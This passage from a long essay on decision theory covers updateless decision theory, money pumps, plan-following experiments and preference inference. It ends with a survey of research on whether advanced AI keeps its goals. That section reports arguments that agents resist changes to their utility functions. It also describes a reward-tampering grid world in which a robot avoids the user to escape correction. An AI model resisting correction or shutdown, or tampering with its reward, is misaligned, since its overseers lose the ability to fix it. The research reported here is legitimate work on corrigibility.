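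In the original problem, though, the man who pays on tails is $100 poorer, and he knows that the outcome that justified the policy did not happen. Another reader changed the problem so that Omega asks for 15 murders, in exchange for an enormous benefit that the coin has already ruled out. If paying $100 is rational because the policy was a good bet, it is hard to see why committing the murders wouldn't be, unless the agent's values forbid murder whatever the benefit.

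Another objection to updateless decision theory is that it relies on an agent's original credences. Readers of the post invented a second being, Nomega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the man's original credence that he would meet Nomega and not Omega was q. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − q) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth q × $10,000. Refusing is better if q is above about 0.33. An updateless man who started with a credence of 0.4 would therefore refuse to pay Omega even when he was certain he had met Omega, because of a possibility he knew to be false.

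Defenders can reply that a sensible person would never have expected to meet Nomega. But the example shows how much the theory depends on using old credences rather than new ones. If the man chose the best policy by his current credences, he would refuse. The theory needs an independent reason to use the earlier credences, and the fact that they recommend a policy of paying is not one.

### Money pumps and predictable regret

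Someone might accept that careful agents can be inconsistent in these ways but deny that it matters. The main argument that it does matter is that such agents harm themselves by their own standards.

Money pumps are the simplest illustration. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any trade he prefers. He starts with computer C and $100. He trades C for B, B for A, and A for C, which leaves him with the computer he started with and $97.

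Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that Alex can lose money even if he sees where the trades are leading. Suppose he already owns computer A, and a dealer will make him up to three offers. He can pay $1 to keep A and end the dealing. If he declines, he can swap A for B and end the dealing. If he declines that too, he can swap A for C. Alex reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. At the second offer he would therefore take B, because he prefers it to C. Declining the first offer would thus leave him with B, so he pays $1 to keep A, which he could have kept for nothing by declining all three offers.

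The bettor can lose money much as someone with circular preferences can, although her own preferences are not circular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe how this happens to someone who doesn't foresee her change of mind. Suppose she can have the bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 for a bet that also wins on yellow but lets her choose between red and black after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She pays, because she plans to choose black. If she then hears "not yellow", she chooses red. Whatever the ball's color, she ends up with $1 less than if she had taken the free bet.

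If she does foresee the change, she might pay $1 not to hear the news and bet on "black or yellow". Whatever color the ball is, she is then $1 worse off than if she had heard the news for free and bet on black anyway. As with the Dutch book against the teacher, the dollar matters less than the fact that another available plan was better in every case.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gave a more general argument using decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events that end in outcomes. Hammond assumed that an agent's behavior leads to the same outcomes in any two trees that make the same outcomes available, even if the choices come in a different order. He also assumed that at each point the agent treats what remains of the tree as if it were the whole problem, and that it can deal with every possible finite tree. Such an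 agent must satisfy two conditions:

- The independence axiom: if it prefers one option to another, it still does when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.
- The sure-thing principle: its preference between two plans does not depend on what happens in cases where they have the same outcome.

If small changes in probability also never make the agent's choices change abruptly, the agent must maximise expected utility. The bettor is ruled out because her preference between betting on red and betting on black depends on the prize for yellow.

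In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Hammond presents a revised version in terms of regret. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage about a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems small. But the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Buying the radio would therefore be a mistake he could recognise beforehand, and Hammond means regret over mistakes of this kind, not over bad luck.

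This argument is strong against a careless buyer but weaker against the bettor, who has already thought about her choices. Hammond's assumptions include both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, so someone who rejects either can accept the proof and reject the conclusion. Money-pump arguments, which Gustafsson defends in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) as support for most of the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, have a similar limitation. According to the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, they assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach.

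Becoming an expected utility maximiser wouldn't solve everything either, since the man who met Omega was already one. Hammond's trees can't represent his problem because they give each path a fixed outcome, but what he would have received on heads depends on what he would do on tails.

### Planning around the change

The bettor can accept that she will change her mind and choose the best plan she will actually carry out. Siniscalchi defends this kind of sophisticated planning, which keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency. A bettor who plans this way will pay to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the data, and think she should be embarrassed.

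Siniscalchi replies that the agent is paying for the ability to commit herself and has nothing against information. If she could bind herself to a plan, hearing the news could never leave her worse off, just as in Good's theorem. Suppose that without the news she could bet only on "red or yellow", worth $10, or on black alone, worth nothing. With the news, she could plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black if it isn't, which would be worth $20. The news would then be worth $10 to her if she could trust herself to follow that plan. But she knows that she would choose red instead of black, so the news is worth nothing.

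People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves, as when a smoker throws away his cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the bettor's case is different, because the smoker can't get rid of his craving by thinking about it, while the bettor is protecting herself from her own way of handling evidence, which she could change. Siniscalchi answers that she has already had the chance to reconsider, and that if her preferences survive reflection, calling them embarrassing only expresses a different preference.

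Al-Najjar and Weinstein seem right that it is strange for an ideal reasoner to treat its own future reasoning as an obstacle. It is less clear what the bettor should change. Adopting a credence of 1/3 in each color would remove the conflict, but nothing she knows about the urn supports that credence over any other.

### Letting the past count

Another response is to keep dynamic consistency and reject consequentialism. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that risks a person has already borne can still matter to her. In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She would be equally happy to give it to either child, but prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she still prefers a toss to giving the treat straight to his sister, and asks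 her to toss again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

The mother seems reasonable, and it would be odd if consistency required her to keep tossing the coin. Similarly, the bettor might choose black after hearing "not yellow" because she remembers that yellow would also have won. Black was part of a safe bet, and she accepted the risk of losing that bet.

A defender of Hammond could say that losing a fair toss is a different outcome for the son from never having had a chance. If the description of the outcomes includes fairness, the mother doesn't violate consequentialism. This is the same move as including the runner's expectations in the description of her outcomes, and it works well for the mother because people recognisably care about fairness. The bettor has no one to treat fairly, so it is harder to say what she would care about.

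Her choices can also depend on money she has already spent. Suppose, in an example adapted from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that she begins with a choice between red and black and can pay to make yellow a winning color as well. If this costs $9, she pays and plans to choose black, since black is then worth $20 − $9 = $11 to her, more than the $10 that red is worth without paying. If it costs $11, she doesn't pay and plans to choose red. She then hears "not yellow". If she keeps to her plans, she chooses black in one case and red in the other, although she has the same information about the urn in both and the payment doesn't affect what she can still win.

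Hanany and Klibanoff showed how such an agent could update its beliefs so that it wants to keep to its plan. After paying $9, the bettor would discard every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls. Black and red would then each have a probability of at least 1/3 given "not yellow", so she is willing to choose black. If she hadn't paid, she would discard nothing. She therefore ignores some mixtures only because considering them would make her abandon her plan. Siniscalchi thinks the complaint that her beliefs depend on past spending is overdone, since the cost only determines which plan was best to begin with, but agrees that achieving consistency this way has a serious drawback. Ambiguity is supposed to reflect what a person knows, and here it would also depend on what she had intended to do.

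### Keeping to the plan anyway

Edward McClennen's resolute agent does not have to adjust her beliefs. She can admit that red now looks better and still choose black, because that was her plan. She hears the news, pays nothing, and gets the bet she valued at $20. A resolute man who had planned to pay Omega would hand over the $100. Updateless decision theory goes further by requiring him to pay even if he never had the chance to make a plan.

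Following a plan against your present preference has strange results in other cases. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will already be in your account by the afternoon. But if you know you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, you probably can't intend tonight to drink it.

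According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and Gauthier hold that you should form the plan and then drink the toxin, because people who deliberate this way become millionaires. Many philosophers find it absurd that reason could require someone to make herself ill for nothing.

The case for resoluteness seems strongest when sticking to the plan leaves the agent better off as things actually turn out, as it did for the marathon runner. The toxin drinker at least has her million dollars, which she would not have if she had been unable to commit herself. The man who pays Omega on tails, however, gets nothing, and the bettor who chooses black may lose to a red ball. Their only defence is that they followed a policy that was good by their earlier judgement.

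### Judging one moment at a time

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the assumption behind the dispute, that an agent has to be coherent over time. On his view, often called time-slice rationality, every requirement of rationality concerns what someone believes and prefers at a single time. The bettor can therefore be rational both when she plans to choose black and when she later chooses red, as long as her attitudes are coherent at each of those times.

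Hedden compares a person at different times to different people. Two people can each act rationally and together produce a result that both dislike. Similarly, a money pump would reveal a conflict between earlier and later selves without showing that any of them had reasoned badly. If someone could split into two people, it would be unclear which of them had to keep to her earlier plans, and Hedden argues that neither should have to settle this question of personal identity before knowing what it is rational to do. He also thinks that what is rational for someone depends on her present state of mind, so a person who has completely forgotten a plan isn't irrational to ignore it.

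Planning is still useful on this view. The bettor can predict her later choices as she might predict a colleague's, and pay to avoid the news if that seems best. But the view removes the usual objection to people who change their minds for no reason. If at noon someone is confident of rain, and at one o'clock she is confident of dry weather without any new evidence, Hedden can say that the evidence supports only one of these opinions. But this assumes, controversially, that a body of evidence never permits more than one set of credences.

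Preferences are more difficult, because evidence may not settle what someone should want for its own sake. A man might book a trip every morning and cancel it every evening, losing his deposit each time, because his fundamental preferences about travel change twice a day. Hedden could criticise him for failing to foresee these changes. But if he foresees them and cannot prevent them, he is fully rational on this view, even though he loses money every day.

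## What experiments show about human choices

Most of the people in the examples so far were imaginary, with stipulated utilities. Experimenters have to infer what real people value from their choices and statements. They can still test whether people respond to news as the standard view predicts and whether people follow their own plans.

### News that should make no difference

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) gave students a problem about someone who has just taken a tough exam and doesn't know whether she passed. She can buy a cheap trip to Hawaii, but the offer ends tomorrow and she gets her grade the day after. She can also pay a non-refundable $5 to hold the price until she has her grade. Other students read versions in which she already knew the result. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) report the students' choices in *Reason-based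 choice*.

| | Buy the trip | Don't buy it | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (67 students) | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed (67 students) | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Doesn't know (66 students) | 32% | 7% | 61% |

An agent with fixed utilities that conditionalises has reason to pay to wait for news only if the news might change what it does. Another 123 students said what they would do in each case, and two thirds made the same choice whether they had passed or failed. About a third therefore had a reason to wait for the grade, yet 61 per cent of the students who didn't know theirs paid to wait. Some probably just wanted time to think, since about 30 per cent paid even when they knew the result. Curiosity doesn't explain the rest, because paying doesn't make the grade arrive any sooner. Shafir and colleagues suggest that a student who passed sees the trip as a reward and one who failed sees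 it as a consolation, while one who doesn't know has no definite reason to go.

In the second problem, 98 students imagined that they had just played a game with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and could play again. After a win, 69 per cent accepted, and after a loss, 59 per cent did, but only 36 per cent accepted when they didn't know the result. The sure-thing principle implies that anyone who would play again after either a win or a loss should also play again without knowing the result.

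Here too the reasons for playing again differ. A winner can do so without ending up behind, while a loser has a chance to recover the loss. To test this explanation, the experimenters added $400 to both outcomes of the first game, so that nobody could end up behind. With 171 new participants, 69 per cent agreed to play again after the smaller win, 75 per cent after the larger one, and 73 per cent without knowing which they had won. Once the same reason applied in both cases, not knowing the outcome no longer put people off.

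Group percentages like these are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose half of a group would play again only after a win and the other half only after a loss, and nobody would play without knowing. The percentages would be 50, 50 and 0, but no individual would have violated the sure-thing principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, work out what such percentages can show. Let a and b be the proportions who would act after each of the two results, and c the proportion who would act without knowing. If everyone obeys the principle, then

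a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ a + b.

When Tversky and Shafir put the gambling problem to separate groups, the proportion who chose to play again was 0.69 after a win, 0.57 after a loss and 0.38 when the result was unknown. The first two figures imply that at least 0.26 would play after either result (0.69 + 0.57 − 1). Since 0.38 is above that minimum, everyone in those groups could have been consistent. The same is true of the figures for the trip. The better evidence comes from the 98 students who answered all three versions of the gambling problem. Thirty of them violated the principle, and 26 of those would have played after a win and after a loss but refused when they didn't know the result.

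One related result fails the test. Shafir and Tversky had 80 people play prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know, which is well above the limit of 19 per cent. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player might treat her own choice as evidence of what someone like her will do, and she loses that reason to cooperate once she knows the other's choice.

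Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the trip and gambling problems online with 890 people. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The trip effect was 0.30, slightly larger than the original 0.22. The gambling effect was 0.11, down from 0.26, and its confidence interval included zero. The results were similar whether each person answered one version or all of them. The willingness to pay to postpone a decision therefore seems real, but the gambling result is doubtful.

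According to Tversky and Shafir, people obey the sure-thing principle once they realize what they would prefer given each result. This suggests that the students who waited had not thought through the two cases, whereas the teacher with the umbrella had done so before she heard the forecast. The students would then have had no plan to abandon, and the experiments would be evidence about how people reason, not about whether their values are stable.

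### Plans and what people do

To test dynamic consistency directly, an experimenter has to know what people planned. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier attempts in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* before reporting their own.

One experiment examined a well-known puzzle. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pattern, because the second choice is the same as the first with every probability divided by four. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) identified four principles that together rule out the pattern, and tested each one separately. Participants violated only timing independence, which says that it should not matter whether someone commits to an option before a chance event or chooses after it. This suggests the puzzle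 partly reflects dynamic inconsistency, though the participants were not reacting to money they had won or lost.

Barkan and Busemeyer (2003) studied reactions to wins and losses. Their participants had to take a first gamble and planned in advance what to do about a second. They planned to bet more after a loss than after a gain, whereas participants in two other experiments planned the opposite. But in all three experiments, participants actually took more risk after a loss.

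Heimer and colleagues studied how people planned trades with their own money, using the records of 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, most of whom were betting on exchange rates. The brokerage required anyone who opened a position to set a gain and a loss at which the position would close automatically. Of these traders, 46 per cent most often set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, and 32 per cent most often did the reverse. The others mostly kept the default of equal limits.

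Traders could change these limits later, and often did. They most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing money, and most often sold before reaching the gain limit when it was making money. In the median position, after allowing for borrowed money, the gain limit began 3.94 percentage points larger than the loss limit. By the time traders closed their positions, the median loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

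These traders might have learned something that justified a change. The median position lasted only 3.6 hours, which left little time for news, but a trader could have thought that a falling price was informative. In the laboratory version, the experimenters offered 295 people a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing 50 cents and told them the odds, so participants had no good reason to treat a loss as informative. One group could gamble only once. A second group could gamble up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. A third group could do the same but first had to set binding limits on their gains and losses.

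Among the people who set limits and chose to gamble, 84 per cent planned to stop after a smaller loss than gain. On average, they planned to stop once they had lost $4.20 or won $7.99. By contrast, the people who decided as they went along were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it.

Comparing groups is more informative here than it was for the disjunction effect, even though the planners and the people without plans were different individuals. The experimenters assigned people at random, so the plans of one group are a good estimate of what the other would have planned. If everyone did what they would have planned, about the same proportion of each group should have stopped after a win. Somewhat fewer people started gambling when they couldn't set limits, but the result held after a cautious adjustment for this. In a further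 experiment, some participants set limits they could later override, and 80.7 per cent of those who reached a limit carried on gambling.

Heimer and colleagues think that cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky developed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, explains this best. In that theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further dollar won or lost matters less to them. They also give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose a woman can bet $1 on a coin toss up to twice. She values winning $1 at 10 and winning $2 at 18, and she values losing those amounts at −10 and −18. She gives a probability of 1/2 a weight of 0.45 and a probability of 1/4 a weight of 0.3.

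| Her choice | Value of tossing | Value of not tossing |
|---|---|---|
| A single toss on its own | 0 | 0 |
| Two tosses, planning to stop after a loss | 0.9 | 0 |
| A second toss after a win | 8.1 | 10 |
| A second toss after a loss | −8.1 | −10 |

The plan appeals to her because she gives extra weight to its 1/4 chance of winning $2 (0.3 × 18 − 0.45 × 10 = 0.9). But if she wins the first toss, she prefers to keep her dollar, and if she loses, she prefers to try to win it back. Winning the first toss doubles her probability of reaching $2, but raises the weight she gives it only from 0.3 to 0.45. For someone who maximised expected utility and conditionalised, the weight would also double, and she would stick to the plan.

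Her actual behavior is worth −0.9 to her at the start, so if she foresees it and can't commit herself, she won't begin. This fits the finding that people were 13 percentage points more likely to start gambling when they could set binding limits, which suggests that some of them knew they would otherwise depart from their plans. Limits they could override attracted them about as much but did little to restrain them. Present bias does not explain the pattern, because it gives no reason to gamble longer after losses and stop sooner after wins.

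It isn't obvious whether the plan or the departure from it is the mistake. The woman finds her plan attractive because she overweights small probabilities, which isn't clearly rational either. To try to settle this, the experimenters recruited 160 more participants. After the first round, instead of asking whether they wanted to continue, the experimenters asked them to state the most they were willing to win or lose in total, including the first round's result. The options were the same, but people now chose to stop after smaller losses than gains, as the planners had. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for treating the plan as what people really want. It is some support, but rewording a question can create the preference it seems to reveal, as the survey about communist reporters suggested.

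### Correcting people's facts

Experiments on political opinions come closer to what people usually mean by changing their minds. An experimenter gives some people accurate information, confirms that their beliefs have changed, and then asks which policies they want.

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues gave information about income inequality and taxes to randomly chosen people in a sample of about 4,000 Americans. The information made them much more likely to regard inequality as a serious problem, but only slightly changed the taxes and benefits they wanted. The exception was the estate tax. Support for it more than doubled when people learned how few estates pay it, and the effect was still there a month later.

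The standard view would predict the estate tax result. Suppose a voter values the tax's revenue at 3 and would lose 10 if her own family had to pay. If her credence that they would have to pay is 0.5, the tax is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to her and she opposes it. When she learns how few families pay, her credence drops to 0.01, the tax is worth 2.9 to her, and she supports it, although she cares about her family's money as much as before.

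The change in her preference equals the change in her credence multiplied by what depends on it, here 0.49 × 10 = 4.9. A voter who opposes all inheritance taxes on principle could revise the same belief by the same amount without changing her preference. A large change in belief with a small change in preference is therefore not a sign of irrationality, since the preference may depend on something else. In the case of inequality, trust in government seems to be one such factor. Someone can become convinced that a problem is serious without believing that the government would use new taxes to solve it.

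Correcting beliefs about immigration has had even less effect. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Hopkins, Sides and Citrin report seven survey experiments over 11 years. Americans tended to overestimate the number of immigrants. Accurate figures lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. Perhaps those attitudes were never based on the number of immigrants. It may also be that people guess high numbers because they dislike immigration.

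The same kind of news can also affect people differently depending on their other views. In *Richer (and Holier) than Thou?*, Karadja, Möllerström and Seim (2017) told Swedes where they stood in the income distribution. Most had thought they were poorer compared with others than they really were. Those who learned this wanted less redistribution on average, but the change came from people who already leaned to the right. We would expect this if policy preferences depend partly on beliefs about income and partly on values that the experiment did not change.

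These studies provide little evidence that information changes basic values, though few were designed to find it. Someone who comes to see inequality as a serious problem might care more about equality than before, or she might care just as much but have learned that there is more inequality than she thought. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by asking only how serious the problem is.

### Why choices alone rarely settle the matter

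The difficulty is not limited to badly worded surveys. Consider two homeowners who can buy any mixture of flood insurance and ordinary savings. The first has a credence of 0.1 that there will be a flood, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to her after a flood as in a dry year. The second has a credence of 0.25 and values a dollar equally in both cases. For a contract that pays x dollars if there is a flood and y dollars if there isn't, their expected utilities are

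0.1 × 3x + 0.9 × y = 0.3x + 0.9y

0.25 × x + 0.75 × y = 0.25x + 0.75y.

The second expected utility is always five sixths of the first, so the two women rank every possible contract in the same order. If one homeowner's credence in a flood rose from 0.1 to 0.25 and she stopped giving extra value to money after a flood, no insurance company could detect the change from her choices of contract. If she bought more insurance, her purchases alone would not show whether she had come to think a flood more likely or to value money after a flood more.

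In an exchange with Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, the economist Robin Hanson said that for any pair of credences and utilities, many other pairs produce the same choices. He chooses among them by treating credences as about the world and utilities as about the person. A change in choices then belongs in the utilities if it comes from a change in the person, and in the credences if it comes from a change in what she believes about the world. Dai replied that beliefs are partly about the person too, since people's beliefs often change when the people themselves change, even if the outside world stays the same. Dai suspected that there was a line between the objective and subjective parts of preference but that it might lie somewhere else, and admitted that this was only a vague idea.

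Hanson's rule is a sensible convention, but an observer can't apply it without already knowing why the homeowner bought more insurance.

An observer can make progress by adding assumptions about how people go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a statistical method that infers people's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It considers many possible descriptions of a person. Each description θ specifies her utilities, her beliefs, how strongly she discounts the future, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how random her choices are. It then applies Bayes' rule to what she does:

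P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Probability shifts from descriptions that made her actions unlikely to those that made them likely.

The examples take place on a simple map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way, and goes in. If she had only wanted a donut, she could have gone to a closer branch. The method infers that either she chose almost at random or she is naive about temptation, in which case she values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by much. Beth goes to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store. She may be sophisticated about temptation, but if the noodle shop is closed, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

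Counting a person's choices can therefore be misleading. For someone who went to the donut store twice and took Beth's long route to the cafe once, the method gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to judge these cases. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had chosen the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Others, who knew neither fact, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut store better than the other. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the cafe. This is close to the method's 0.59, but also to an even split, given the margin of error of 7 points. The experiments show that the method agrees fairly well with human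 judges, but they don't show that it can identify what anyone wants, because the walkers were imaginary.

The homeowners' problem also applies to this method. It can distinguish a false belief from a temptation because it assumes that temptation has a particular mathematical form and that people know less about some things than others. Under weaker assumptions, more explanations would fit the same walk equally well.

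### Experiments that could separate the views

A better experiment would measure credences and preferences separately, before and after the news. Suppose a town is considering closing its main street to cars. Researchers could ask residents how likely they think shops are to lose customers, whether they would want the closure if they knew shops would lose customers, and whether they would want it if they knew shops wouldn't. They would then show a random half of the residents the results of a similar town's closure and ask everyone the same questions again.

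On the standard view, residents' answers about each of the two cases should stay the same, and their overall support should change only as much as their credences imply. The estate tax result fits this pattern, although the original experiment did not measure enough to confirm it. If residents' answers about the two cases also changed, that would be some evidence that their values had changed. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had described the cases in enough detail to rule out other things residents might have learned. The residents who saw no results would show how much people's answers change with time alone.

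To test whether utilities depend on beliefs, researchers would have to change what people expect without changing what they can get. They could tell some participants a week in advance that they would probably receive a prize, tell others only on the day, and then offer everyone the same choice between that prize and another. If the early group were more attached to the prize, the prize itself could not explain the difference. The gambling experiments don't test this, because losing money is also a different experience from winning it.

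The view that a rational agent may depart from its plans relies on cases where the odds are partly unknown, such as Ellsberg's urn. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested people with a version of this urn and found that most ambiguity-averse participants satisfied consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency, like the bettor who planned to choose black and then chose red. To confirm that ambiguity was the cause, researchers could tell half of the participants how many black balls there were and see whether the reversals disappeared. The traders and gamblers also departed from their plans, but ambiguity cannot explain the laboratory gamblers' behavior because they knew the odds.

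It is less clear that the people who make Ellsberg's choices have a considered attitude to uncertainty. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa compared the usual form of his problem and others with versions that drew attention to the cases where people's choices mattered. Much of the anomalous behavior came from people choosing differently in the two versions, which suggests that they hadn't fully thought through the usual one. But Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that many people still violated the sure-thing principle after reading an argument for it, and a recent experiment found the same. Researchers could therefore show participants their conflicting choices and ask whether they want to change one. People who revised their plan would be treating it as the mistake, while people who kept both choices would be the best human examples of the fourth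 view.

The experiments with the main street and the urn would ask people, before they learn the news, what they would want after learning it. Asking this may make people think through cases they would otherwise have ignored or feel bound by their answers, so some participants should answer only after the news.

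## Whether an advanced AI would keep its goals as it learns

The teacher with the umbrella had a reason to want her utilities to stay the same until she heard the forecast, but she couldn't ensure that they would. An AI that could read and rewrite its own program might be able to keep its utilities the same. Several researchers have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would use any such ability to keep its goals, however much it learned.

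### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a similar argument about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. A final goal is therefore a kind of fundamental preference.

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
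2. How well the world meets this goal depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. Later, the agent will pursue whatever final goal it has then.
4. So the agent will usually achieve more of its present goal if it keeps that goal.
5. The agent judges all its options by its present goal, including the option of changing the goal.
6. It therefore usually has a reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro's example in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) is a robot that wants only to play chess. Suppose it plays ten games a day, and someone proposes to make it value checkers equally. It would then play five games of each. This would score 10 under the new utility function, the same as its ten chess games score now, but only 5 under its present one. The robot makes the decision with its present utility function, so it resists the change.

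Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, and expects an intelligent agent to change its other goals routinely as it learns. For example, if the robot discovers that its favorite opening loses, it will stop wanting to play it.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) asks whether a very intelligent machine could notice that its final goal isn't worth pursuing. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so its present goal will nearly always win. Häggström argues that if it did switch because ecosystems were worthier, its goal all along had been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along.

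That reply is a little too easy, because one can describe any AI that changes its goal as having had a deeper goal all along, just as one can explain any change of fashion by a fixed wish for distinction. Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The argument is more informative as a prediction about agents with a particular design.

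### Which agents would protect their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that choose, at every step, both an action and the utility function they will have at the next step. Whether such an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to choose its later acts | What it does |
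|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | Gives itself a goal that is easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Itself as it is now | Has no preference either way |
| Realistic | Its present one | Itself as it will be by then | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose a chess program gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. A hedonistic program makes the replacement because it will then rate every outcome as perfect, which leaves it no reason to try to win at chess. If it discounts each further step by 10 per cent, its expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, the most any plan could offer.

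An ignorant program assumes that it will keep choosing moves as it does now, however it modifies itself. It therefore expects no gain or loss from using a bug that lets it replace its utility function, and might do so by accident. A realistic program predicts that it would stop trying to win after the replacement. That outcome is bad by its present utility function, so it doesn't use the bug.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will still act optimally by its original utility function after any change it chooses to make to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had reached a similar conclusion, but only for agents that won't modify themselves unless they strictly gain by it. An agent therefore needs more than intelligence to preserve its goal. It must also foresee how a change would affect its behavior and judge the result by its present goal. Ordinary reinforcement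 learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, creates a hedonistic incentive instead.

A serious disadvantage of a realistic agent is that it will resist its designers' attempts to fix its utility function if they gave it the wrong one. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) examined this problem using a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want it to deliver diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock delivered and −1 for each diamond. If the robot walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The robot can also step on tiles that switch the signs of the two rewards.

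| How the robot chooses | What it does | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the most reward, from whatever function it has | Makes both rewards +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and considers that the function may change | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores that the function may change | Neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles | Diamonds |
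| Tries to find out what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The robot that considers the change predicts that it would deliver diamonds once corrected. With two rocks and one diamond, avoiding the user is worth 2 by its present function, and meeting the user is worth −1. The robot that ignores the change plans as if its present function would guide all its later moves, so it sees no harm in walking past the user. It receives the correction and then follows the new function.

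These two robots are much like the sophisticated and naive savers. Naivety harmed the saver by her own standards, and it harms the robot by the standards of its first reward function. But that function was a mistake, and people can correct it because the robot is naive. However, a naive robot won't protect its reward function from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it is more important to guard the function or to let users change it.

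The last robot in the table fits the standard view best. It has one fixed goal, to do what the user wants, and its preference for rocks or diamonds follows from that goal and its beliefs about the user. It has no reason to resist a correction it regards as good evidence. However, it may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative, and it might go to undesirable lengths to learn more, such as interrogating the user by force.

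### An AI that distrusts its later self

An agent can come to disagree with its earlier self even if nobody changes its program. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out that most ways of discounting the future cause such disagreement, and that economists' usual definition of rationality doesn't rule them out. An AI might acquire a utility function that discounts in one of these ways by accident, by copying human preferences, or because its programmers chose it.

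In one example, an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the agent prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday, which it values at 10, to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8. On Tuesday, it prefers the reward of 16, because it now values that at 16 and the reward of 30 at 15.

The saver with the same problem had to pay a bank to lock up her money. An AI could instead change its utility function from

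Σₜ U(rₜ) / (1 + t) to Σₜ U(rₜ) / (1 + t + m),

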